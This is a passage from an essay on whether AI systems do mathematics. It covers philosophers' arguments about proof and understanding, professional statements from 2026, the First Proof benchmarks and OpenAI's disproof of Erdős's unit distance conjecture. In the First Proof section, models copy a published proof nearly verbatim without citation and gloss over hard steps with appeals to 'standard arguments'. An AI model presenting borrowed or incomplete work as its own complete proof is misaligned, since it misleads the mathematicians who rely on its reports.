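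Formal correctness isn't sufficient. Lean will accept a proof that 482,117 + 96,338 = 578,455, and a program could produce millions of such theorems a day without adding anything to mathematics. Weatherall and Wolfson therefore require that a theorem interest mathematicians in some field, and that its proof help them understand the structures they study. They add that the most important work is often finding the right definitions, which a proof checker can't evaluate. Many supporters of the Standard View accept all this, because they meant only to explain how proofs justify theorems.

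The claim that formal correctness isn't necessary is more surprising. Weatherall and Wolfson don't offer an accepted proof that nobody could formalise, and they doubt that one exists. If mathematicians accepted a proof that fitted no known formal system, logicians would get excited and try to build one that it did fit. Weatherall and Wolfson regard logic as a mathematical theory of how mathematicians reason, so it describes sound proofs without making them sound, just as a physicist's equations describe the Earth's orbit without causing it.

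Their main evidence is a series of fruitful mistakes. In 1895 Henri Poincaré published *Analysis Situs*, which founded algebraic topology, the use of algebra to study shapes. It contained so many errors that he wrote five supplements. He claimed, for example, that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere (roughly, the same count of holes) must be a sphere. He later found a counterexample and asked whether a stricter test would identify the sphere. His question became the Poincaré conjecture, and work connected with it won three Fields Medals. Grigori Perelman, who proved it, turned down a fourth medal and a million-dollar prize.

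Gottlob Frege tried to derive mathematics from logic. Shortly before his last volume appeared, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the system contained a contradiction. It allowed a set of all sets that aren't members of themselves, and such a set would be a member of itself exactly when it wasn't. Attempts to remove the contradiction produced modern set theory, and Lean uses a descendant of the theory of types that Russell devised for the same purpose. Solomon Lefschetz, whose work led to another large field, had a reputation for stating only true theorems but always giving incorrect proofs.

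Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge that these failed arguments were not proofs and that mathematicians eventually need correct arguments to justify a theorem. They think the value of proof lies in the whole process of finding, criticising and repairing arguments. The history supports this view, but it also shows how much the process depends on mathematicians caring about correctness, since Poincaré's false claim led to progress because he found out that it was false.

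The argument also applies to machines' mistakes. If Poincaré's errors were valuable because of what other people did with them, then ChatGPT's failed proofs were valuable too, because Ernest Ryu picked out the correct parts.

### Proofs that people can share

In December 2026, a few weeks after the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede divided mathematicians' unhappiness about AI into practical worries (above all about jobs), complaints that companies have broken the profession's norms, and a deeper concern about what a proof is. They write that for most of history, a person who wanted to prove a new theorem had to understand the ideas that make it true. Those ideas usually grew out of existing mathematics, and other mathematicians could then use them.

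De Toffoli and Duede conclude that proofs have done their job because people could understand them and could pass on and discuss the ideas in them. As with Easwaran's transferable proofs, a reader doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result. De Toffoli and Duede accept that many people regard formal proof as the ideal, but suggest that the flood of AI formalisations may lead mathematicians to look for a different ideal.

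A formal check can also justify belief in a theorem, so their account works better as a description of what mathematicians hope to get from a proof. It is an objection only to enormous formal proofs, because people can understand and share a short proof from a model.

The article's title calls the Riemann proof an "empty triumph", which goes too far. Mathematicians had already proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". In 1901, for instance, Helge von Koch used it to bound the error in the standard estimate, Li(x), of the number of primes up to x, written π(x). If the hypothesis is true, there is a constant C such that, for all x ≥ 2,

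|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x.

The "if" is no longer needed, and a mathematician can use the bound without understanding any of the new proof. Weatherall and Wolfson grant that merely knowing a theorem is true can help people prove others. So by their own standard, a proof that nobody understands can still contribute to what mathematicians do.

### Three public statements

In 2026, mathematicians also responded as a profession to AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June, grew out of a conference in September 2025. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), a working group of 16 researchers from 15 universities drafted it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people signed it.

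On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which one of them, Terence Tao, posted on his blog. A week later it had more than 7,000 signatures, as Proofs and Prompts noted when it published two replies. The Association for Human Mathematics issued the third statement, the *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on 20 November, the day the proof was announced.

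All three mix claims about what AI can do with claims about values, credit and corporate power. The table separates them.

| Statement | What AI can do | What mathematics is for | Credit and responsibility | Companies and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration, June | AI tools can write plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. Companies have an incentive to overstate their products' abilities. | Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. | Credit and responsibility belong to people. Models often fail to cite the work they draw on. | Researchers may start to choose questions because they suit machines. Governments should regulate the industry. |
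| Fields medallists, September | Models can solve major open problems in many fields. | Solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. | Rushed announcements raise questions of attribution and plagiarism. | The companies' goals and those of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". |
| Association for Human Mathematics, November | No mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the Riemann proof is correct. | The proof doesn't advance understanding as a century of earlier work on the hypothesis did. | Nobody can reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof, or even to understand it. | AI companies hold dangerous power over science and need democratic oversight. |

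Only the claims in the first column are about what AI can do, and none of the three groups denies that AI can prove theorems. The Leiden working group was the most wary, but it said it was describing the technology of May 2026, before the largest results. The medallists wrote three months later and acknowledged the models' ability in their first sentence. The Association for Human Mathematics comes closest to doubting a proof, but the Lean and Mathlib communities have since certified that proof. Mathematicians don't have "full certainty" about most long proofs by people either.

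The complaints about power and credit are separate from the one about understanding. If a public university owned the model, and the model cited every source it used, that would answer most of what the three groups wrote about power and much of what they wrote about credit. But a 17-million-line proof would be no easier to understand. If a company's model wrote very clear proofs, that would help people understand the mathematics but wouldn't reduce the company's power.

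Complaints about power matter a great deal to the critics who make them. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told the news agency AFP that the main AI labs are in "a competition to the death" and use mathematics to attract investment, as reported in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). He connects this with the argument about understanding in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), where he writes that industry publicity gives people a distorted picture of a subject whose main goal is to expand human understanding. He may be right about the publicity, but a company's motive for seeking a proof doesn't affect whether its model proved the theorem.

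The medallists are more specific than the other groups about what is at risk. They write that famous problems have served as landmarks, because solving one was a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until they could teach them to students. The medallists fear that a fast supply of bare answers will cut this process short, and that AI's ideas will never "become fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. This is a prediction about how people will behave, so it can be tested in the coming years. The medallists also write that AI could enhance and speed up real mathematical study.

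### Explaining a paper on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) has turned the concern about understanding into a rule. It is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field whose methods are close to those of mathematics. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for STOC's 2027 meeting writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors having to understand the problems. Such authors couldn't explain their result well at the conference or say what to study next.

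Every submission therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author presents the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to appear on screen and to cover the main ideas, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but the talk has to reflect their own understanding. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. The committee says it mainly evaluates the paper, but reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

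Authors may also use AI for the research itself if they disclose any substantive use, although STOC accepts only humans as authors. Someone who got a proof from a model and then studied it until they could explain it well would satisfy the rule. So the committee has adopted Thurston's concern without claiming that a model's theorem isn't mathematics. It has also accepted that a correct paper no longer shows that its authors understand it, which is the change Bessis describes.

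A short talk is a rough test of understanding. A nervous expert may do badly, and a good speaker can rehearse an explanation without being able to answer questions about it. If the talk is recorded, viewers can't ask the questions that would reveal this.

### A definition or a discovery?

Mathematicians emphasized understanding before AI could prove theorems, although defenders of AI may suspect that the emphasis is a response to it. Bessis admits that the objection sounds like "an all-too-convenient excuse", but Thurston was writing about understanding in 1994 and Rav in 1999. The British mathematician Frank Bonsall responded to the computer proof of the four colour theorem by saying that personal understanding was the essential element of a proof, and that nobody could have it if part of the argument was "hidden away in a box". An essay in Boston Review reports that nine out of ten recent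 grant proposals from the author's mathematics department use the word "understand" in their abstracts.

Mathematicians have also valued things other than understanding. G. H. Hardy, a leading figure of the early twentieth century, wrote that exposition was work for second-rate minds. In *As Thurston Says* (2020), Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor compare Thurston's essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers, and find that these mathematicians describe the subject very differently. They warn against treating one much-quoted essay as representative of the whole profession. The profession's prizes also count against Thurston's view, since the million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis was offered for a proof, whether or not the proof improved anyone's understanding.

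The claim that mathematics aims at human understanding accurately describes what many mathematicians have long wanted, and evidence can settle whether a particular proof has improved anyone's understanding. To conclude from this that AI doesn't do mathematics, a critic must also assume that only human understanding counts as mathematics. That assumption is a definition, and mathematicians' own practice doesn't support it.

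Some critics stop short of denying that AI can do mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, grants that machines now produce a real but narrow part of mathematics, which he calls the residue of the work rather than its product. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, values understanding above theorems but thinks that just knowing a statement is true can matter enormously. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested, but he would consider the work unfinished until he understood why the answer was true. Idrissi's position fits the evidence better than a flat denial, since it gives the AI credit for the answer and still explains why a mathematician might be dissatisfied.

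### Proofs that no one person grasps

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies to the medallists that if a proof must give people understanding, some famous human proofs may fail as well. His example is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which no one person has fully absorbed.

One answer is that a group can understand what none of its members understands alone. López-Corona (2026), in *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics*, cites work that treats the classification as knowledge held by a group with a division of labour. Different specialists understood different parts and could answer questions about them. He applies the same idea to teams that include AI. On his account, people remain in charge of a result only if

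- others can trace where each part of it came from,
- at least one of them can reconstruct the decisive reasoning,
- they can find a serious error and work out how far its effects spread,
- they have the power to stop or withdraw the result, and
- they take public responsibility for what they endorse.

Several people may share the competence, as long as someone accountable understands each decisive part. He calls a person "ceremonial" if they sign a result but can't reconstruct its main steps.

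The classification meets this standard and a formal proof that nobody has read does not, so Nguyen's example doesn't defeat the objection. But it shows that critics can't require one person to understand an entire proof. The difference between the two kinds of proof is also one of degree. Levent Alpöge guided the Riemann proof for months and presumably understands a good part of its strategy, if not all the details. And a group's understanding can fade, because specialists retire and younger mathematicians may not want to learn such a long proof.

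Critics can also accept that some proofs by people fall short. Many did so after the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem in 1976, and Bessis says that unintelligible proofs were a problem well before AI, citing the classification of finite simple groups as an example. This position is consistent, but it makes the objection one about unreadable proofs in general rather than about AI specifically.

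### Would a readable exposition be enough?

If a person or a model eventually turned the Riemann proof into a book that a graduate student could follow, the medallists should be pleased, because they describe this as the normal path of a great result from first proof to textbook. The book would also meet De Toffoli and Duede's requirement that people be able to grasp and share a proof, whoever wrote the book. The Association for Human Mathematics would still object to the companies' power.

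Models don't seem to be very good at writing such books yet. Idrissi, who uses them a lot, complained in October 2026 that they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase. Earlier that year the mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Bessis quotes, compared human and AI solutions to ten research questions that mathematicians had set as a test. The human authors often invented useful terms and objects, "while the models usually just plow ahead". Bessis expects machines to overcome this at some point, since he sees nothing magical about the human brain. In the same essay he imagined an AI lab producing a 2-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he didn't expect exactly this to happen. The actual proof came in less than a year and was more than eight times as long.

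Weatherall and Wolfson are harder to satisfy. The mathematician Tim Gowers put to them the possibility of an AI system that writes textbooks and gives lectures on its own theorems, and they agree that it could be as helpful as a good teacher. But they think a model that learned people's interests from past mathematics would extrapolate from old tastes, whereas mathematicians' interests change as their understanding grows. Regular feedback from people might correct this, but they argue that the theorems would still come about for the wrong reasons, because the work wouldn't grow out of anyone's deepening understanding. They call AI-generated text "essentially sterile" and give the credit for any new idea to the person who reads it.

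But no text contains ideas until someone reads it, whether it is *Analysis Situs* or a model's output. Weatherall and Wolfson nearly concede this in a footnote. A reviewer had asked whether a well-written AI proof would be worth more than the work of a lone genius who never shares it. In reply, they agreed that mathematics is a group activity and wrote that an AI proof contributes to it if it stimulates mathematicians as a colleague's work does. This seems to have happened to Ravi Vakil when a proof by Gemini showed him a structure he hadn't noticed.

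Their remaining complaint is that people wouldn't have made the discovery themselves. This differs from Thurston's concern, which is about whether people understand mathematics. If an oracle like Rav's also explained its answers well, human understanding of mathematics would advance faster than ever, which would address Thurston's concern. Rav would still have reason to object, because people would no longer need to invent the methods and concepts that he took to be the essence of the subject.

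## The case that AI does mathematics

Mathematicians usually judge one another by their results. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras, sent G. H. Hardy a letter full of formulas, almost all without proofs. Hardy couldn't tell how Ramanujan had found them, but he concluded from the formulas alone that their author was a mathematician of the highest class. People who hold that AI does mathematics want to judge models in the same way. They argue that a model that produces new, correct and important theorems has done what mathematicians get credit for, regardless of what went on inside it or how few people have understood the proofs so far.

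### The Olympiad gold medals

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and kept to the pupils' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. The Olympiad's markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's work.

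The Olympiad's president said that the organisers couldn't check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Terence Tao pointed out that results depend heavily on the format. He imagined a team leader who gives six pupils several days, lets them work together, submits only their best attempt and reports nothing if they all fail. Pupils who wouldn't normally win a bronze medal might win gold that way. Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the researchers there.

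None of them claimed that the proofs were wrong. But the setters of an Olympiad problem already know a solution, and a talented teenager can find one in a few hours. The medals therefore showed that models could write correct proofs of unfamiliar statements, but not that they could find anything new.

### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians then set a test closer to their own work. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their research. Most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. The group had already proved each answer in about five pages or less, and had never posted or presented the answers. They put encrypted answers online in February and gave everyone a week to try the questions with any AI system.

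*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best public models had solved only two of the ten problems in the group's own trials. OpenAI's entry apparently solved five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Together, the two companies' systems solved about eight, at least in part. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Nobody outside the companies could rule out help from people, although Google said there had been none.

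For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves and allowed only publicly available models. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written which. Several leading models had failed the problems in preliminary tests. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, and the best system solved six or seven, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. No system made much progress on a problem in metric geometry. Referees complained that the systems proved routine steps in great detail and then hurried past the difficult ones, sometimes with a vague appeal to "standard arguments".

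In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of its third batch of ten problems, which gave each system 24 hours and no human input. ProofCouncil, a program built by academics, solved nine. It calls on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and the whole set cost $36 to run, compared with $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

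| Batch | Longest human proof | Who ran the systems | Best single system | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 5 pages | The entrants | 5 or 6 of 10 | About 8, some only in part |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | First Proof | 6 or 7 of 10 | 7 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | First Proof | 9 of 10 | 10 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against pooling the second and third batches because both the problems and the marking changed. In the third batch, a wrong answer could earn a negative score, so leaving a blank was better than guessing. Even so, within a year of the Olympiad medals, models were answering questions that professional mathematicians had needed to answer for their own papers.

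### The unit distance problem

First Proof's questions were new to the models, but the organisers already had the answers. In May 2026 an OpenAI model answered a question that had been open for 80 years.

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if n points are placed on a flat surface. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. A large square grid gives nearly 2n pairs.

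Erdős found a better arrangement by making the grid finer, so that points several steps apart are one unit from each other. Moving a steps across and b steps up covers a distance of √(a² + b²) steps. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², there are 16 ways, counting every direction, to get from one grid point to another √65 steps away. If √65 steps equal one unit, nearly every point in a large grid has 16 others one unit away, which gives almost 8n pairs.

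The extra partners come from factorising. Mathematicians treat the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i² = −1. Such numbers are called Gaussian integers. Among them, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

and both of these lie at distance √65 from zero. Each further prime that splits like this offers another choice of two factors, so it doubles the number of partners. With 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105, each point has 32.

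The supply of useful primes limits this method. The chosen distance has to fit inside the grid, so the product of the primes can't be much larger than n, and it can therefore contain only about log n / log log n different primes. Doubling that many times gives a total of about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, for some constant c. As n grows, c/log log n shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that no fixed exponent above 1 is possible for arbitrarily large n. Most experts agreed with him. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the number of pairs can't exceed a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody had improved much on either bound since.

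An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. It proved that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, n points can be arranged in the plane so that at least n^(1 + δ) pairs are exactly one unit apart.

Erdős had used more and more primes in one number system, whereas the model used larger and larger number systems with a fixed set of primes. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version that needs only one such prime, for example 101. In a suitable number system of size f, 101 splits into f pairs of factors instead of one, so the number of choices it offers grows exponentially with f.

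Each number in such a system has f coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in the plane. Keeping only the first coordinate of every number puts the whole collection in the plane. If two numbers differ by one whose coordinates all have length 1, the corresponding points in the plane are exactly one unit apart. Roughly speaking, the collection contains N = Aᶠ points, each with about Bᶠ partners, where A and B are constants greater than 1. Since

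Bᶠ = (Aᶠ)^(log B / log A) = N^(log B / log A),

the number of pairs grows like N^(1 + δ), with δ = log B / log A. Making the system larger adds points without changing δ, so the gain doesn't fade as it does in Erdős's grid.

The difficult part is keeping B above 1. The numbers in larger systems tend to be more thinly spread, which leaves fewer partners within reach, and some choices of factors don't correspond to any number in the system. The proof requires arbitrarily large systems in which these losses stay smaller than the gain. In the 1960s, Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build such systems, for purposes unrelated to points in the plane.

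In the simplified version, δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value refutes the conjecture. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, used the same strategy to raise δ, and OpenAI (2026) gives his value as 0.014.

People contributed little to the discovery itself. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model produced the argument in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to improve the writing. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them published a simplified version with their comments. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, wrote that if a person had submitted it to *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in mathematics, he would have recommended acceptance "without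 any hesitation".

### From May to October

In the same month, Chaudhuri (2026) reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that a model working with Lean had settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

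On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including one about Ramsey numbers. Suppose every pair of points in a set is joined by a line in one of k colours. If the set is large enough, it must contain a triangle whose sides all have the same colour. The minimum size is 6 points with two colours and 17 with three. OpenAI's model proved that this minimum grows faster than any exponential function of k. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, wrote that he hadn't necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

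In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster showed that Euler's equations for an ideal fluid can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A day later OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and that result also allows an outside force. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, stresses that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of misconduct. András Juhász of Oxford notes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that OpenAI denies its model's training data included private conversations about the work.

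The October release was the largest. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems in it (other reports give 377), out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had tried. OpenAI said the model had fully solved 63% of them and settled special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

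These results make it hard to deny that models produce new and important theorems. Goldberg, who works on combinatorics and probability at Oxford, writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that she didn't believe it until she saw it herself at the end of July. She has since seen models given a single prompt solve problems that she had tried and failed to solve. A typical prompt is an instruction to solve a certain problem, keep trying, check the results and write a Lean proof.

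How often models succeed is less clear. In a 2026 lecture, Tao pointed out that companies announce their successes and not their failures. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood similarly noted that the unit distance proof doesn't show how many times a model had wrongly claimed a proof. The October release is an exception because the number of attempts is known. The model fully solved about 234 of 4,000 problems, or 6%.

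Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, which Thomas Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. Each system had $300 to spend on each problem and had to submit its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. So as of autumn 2026, a model working alone on a modest budget usually failed on a hard open problem. But most mathematicians would fail too, and nobody denies that they do mathematics.

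### What retrieval can't explain

A system can't retrieve an answer that isn't in its training text. The answers to First Proof's questions had never been public, and the proof that Erdős was wrong didn't exist before the model wrote it. This rules out the idea that models only look up stored proofs, but not the weaker view that they do what Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Critics who hold this view say AI's proofs recombine known methods.

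In some cases, AI systems clearly adapt published proofs. Problem 2 in First Proof's second batch closely resembled one that its author, Richard Schwartz, had already solved and published. Three systems solved the new problem, all by adapting his earlier proof. Several of the answers followed his wording almost line by line and kept his labels B, T, D and H, without citing the paper. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a person who did this would have been accused of plagiarism.

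However, one system solved Problem 5 of the same batch, on equations with random terms, by a method that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. The systems also produced novel arguments on two other problems. A single description of what models do, such as "recombining", therefore covers both close copying and work that surprises specialists.

Tao treats this as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it applies or combines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Adamczewski and Bloom add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution lies.

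Most human research also combines known methods, so critics need a further reason to say that recombination isn't mathematics. They could argue that the best mathematicians do something more, and ask whether a model has ever done it. The unit distance proof is a good test because several experts have compared it in detail with earlier work.

### Did the unit distance proof contain a new idea?

The tools were old. Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients to earlier papers on number theory and list work since the 1980s that used similar towers of number systems to build codes and pack spheres. Wood complained that the model's paper didn't properly credit closely related ideas. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American, "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming."

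The new step was to apply these tools to points in the plane, and in particular to let the number system grow without limit. Will Sawin explains why this wasn't obvious. Someone generalising Erdős's grid would naturally try one larger number system, but to a first approximation every fixed system gives the bound Erdős already had, so the calculation gives no reason to try an endless sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but considered it a frightening approach that often fails.

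The nine mathematicians drew different conclusions. Arul Shankar wrote that current models are capable of "original ingenious ideas". Wood thought the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one, though they would have had no particular reason to look. Litt told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case that experts had tried and missed. Bloom asked whether the proof had improved people's understanding of geometry and answered "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory is more relevant to such problems than anyone had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

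Gowers proposed a way to measure what they disagreed about. Imagine giving an expert a series of hints, written as a string of k binary digits, and let t be the time the expert then needs to complete the proof. The difficulty of the proof is the smallest possible value of roughly

2ᵏ + t.

The first term is included because an expert without hints could try every string of that length. There are only 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, but more than a trillion of 40. A proof with short hints is within reach of someone who knows the literature and patiently tries many things, while one with long hints calls for something closer to insight.

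The first hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample. That takes one digit, though Gowers thinks it should count for more because nearly everyone expected the conjecture to be true. A later hint would be to try a sequence of growing number systems. In what he called wild speculation, he guessed that the whole list of hints would be fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof for a related problem about distances would need a longer one. On this measure, the model had a new idea, but one that a well-read mathematician might have found through patient searching.

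That would fit a theory Gowers considered in August, that models are especially good at finding counterexamples. They had solved almost all of their most famous problems up to then by finding one. But he found it hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some N is the sum of three primes. Logically, his theorem refutes the claim that there are exceptions above every N, but nobody would call it a counterexample.

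By October the theory looked weaker, because Leech and colleagues classed only 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. In May, Gowers had also bet that models would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected. The October release and the Riemann proof suggest he was right.

### Who decides what counts

Some defenders of AI focus more on what counts as doing mathematics than on what AI has achieved. Timothy Nguyen, whose reply to the medallists appeared on Proofs and Prompts, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he says that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has kept changing: first geometric constructions, then calculation with symbols, then numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. He expects AI to be the next stage. Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't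 fully understood, so building on a checked machine proof would extend a familiar practice.

He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once attracted great minds and large prizes. Now a satellite receiver does it, and nobody misses the old skill. Sailors wanted to know where they were, so any method that worked would do. The comparison assumes that mathematicians also mainly want the answer, which critics deny. If mathematicians mainly want to know why a theorem is true, a device that gives only the answer hasn't replaced what they were doing. Nguyen's history is more persuasive because it shows that a proof can be mathematics even if earlier generations wouldn't have recognised it as such.

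In *Disgusted by AI?* (2026), Marcus Zibrowius, a professor in Düsseldorf, challenges the critics' account of their own profession. He calls talk of a community built on shared understanding "a feel-good fairy-tale". In his view, mathematicians have always cared most about who was first. He says that explaining a proof earns applause, but being first to complete one can get someone a job. He suggests that few people have ever applied for a grant to make an existing proof easier to follow. He also describes an eminent colleague who worked through a summer holiday to publish a construction from an AI model, because anyone else could have got it by asking the same question.

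On this view, AI companies have taken the profession's rules to an extreme. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, similarly finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. Both are right that critics can't appeal to what the profession has rewarded. But people often reward something because it is easier to measure than what they care about, as Bessis says mathematicians did with theorems. Zibrowius ends by suggesting that the profession's priorities may have been wrong, so he isn't really defending the view that only results matter.

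Juhász thinks mathematics should advance public knowledge, not give researchers a rewarding experience. His reasoning would also apply to cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI in a few weeks but refused because they valued the slow work of running experiments. If mathematical problems matter, he argues, people who want to keep AI away from them must explain how the public would benefit. If they don't matter, it is unclear why the public should pay anyone to study them.

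This is a strong argument against proposals to ban AI from mathematics. It is weaker against critics who would welcome AI's theorems but want to understand them. Juhász's own example is a model that writes a proof people can read and build on. A 17-million-line proof gives the public a fact to use, but few new techniques to study until somebody explains it.

Gowers agreed with much of the declaration that Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published in September, but he declined to sign it. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with a memory that supports the medallists. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes and wrote out the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 and 6. He noticed that repeatedly taking differences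 of nth powers always leads to the constant n!, which is 6 for cubes. He never found the proof, but having tried helped him understand polynomials far better later.

Gowers's main reason for not signing was the medallists' claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He describes a range of attitudes, from mathematicians who solve problems mainly to gain understanding to those who value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He puts himself among those whose temperament the letter seemed to call wrong, and he thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds. He also worried that mathematicians might become bitterly divided.

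Gowers has had early access to OpenAI's models, though the company has never paid him. He also had reason to resent their success, because his group at Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people prove them, and language models removed much of the point of that work.

His argument counts against any single definition of the aim of mathematics, including the view that only results matter. A critic who says that the goal is understanding is right about some mathematicians but not others. A model that solves problems is doing the same thing as mathematicians who mainly want to solve them.

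### Choosing questions and building theories

Many mathematicians stand between the critics and the enthusiasts, accepting that AI solves problems that people set but saying that it doesn't yet choose the questions or build the theories needed to answer them. First Proof took this view from the start. It divided research into creating questions, developing new concepts and frameworks, and finding proofs, and said that its test covered only the last. It pointed out that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture needed William Thurston's new way of thinking about shapes and Richard Hamilton's equation for how shapes change.

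A report from Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences makes a similar claim. According to the summary that Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, people will remain essential for finding promising questions, supplying key ideas and developing understanding. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes him about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it can do in minutes what used to take him hours. He compares this to flying from London to Rome on a plane that is ten times faster, when passengers still have to get to the airport and wait to board.

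The claim about key ideas was already out of date when the report appeared in October. Nobody gave OpenAI's model the idea of letting the number systems grow, and most of the company's October results came from a single prompt. People still supply key ideas in some projects, and may have done so during the months of guidance behind the Riemann proof, but models no longer always need that help.

The claim about choosing questions fits the evidence better. Every famous result of 2026 answered a question that people had asked, often decades earlier, and OpenAI got its October results by working through a long list of such questions. AI also still seems weak at building theory, judging by Litt's comparison of human and AI solutions to First Proof's first ten questions.

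Nobody has properly tested whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, and Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposals for measuring this. A company can also announce a solved problem much more easily than a good question, because it may take years to find out that a question was good. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon reach a high level at asking questions and building theories, and Juhász also thinks its weakness at theory may not last.

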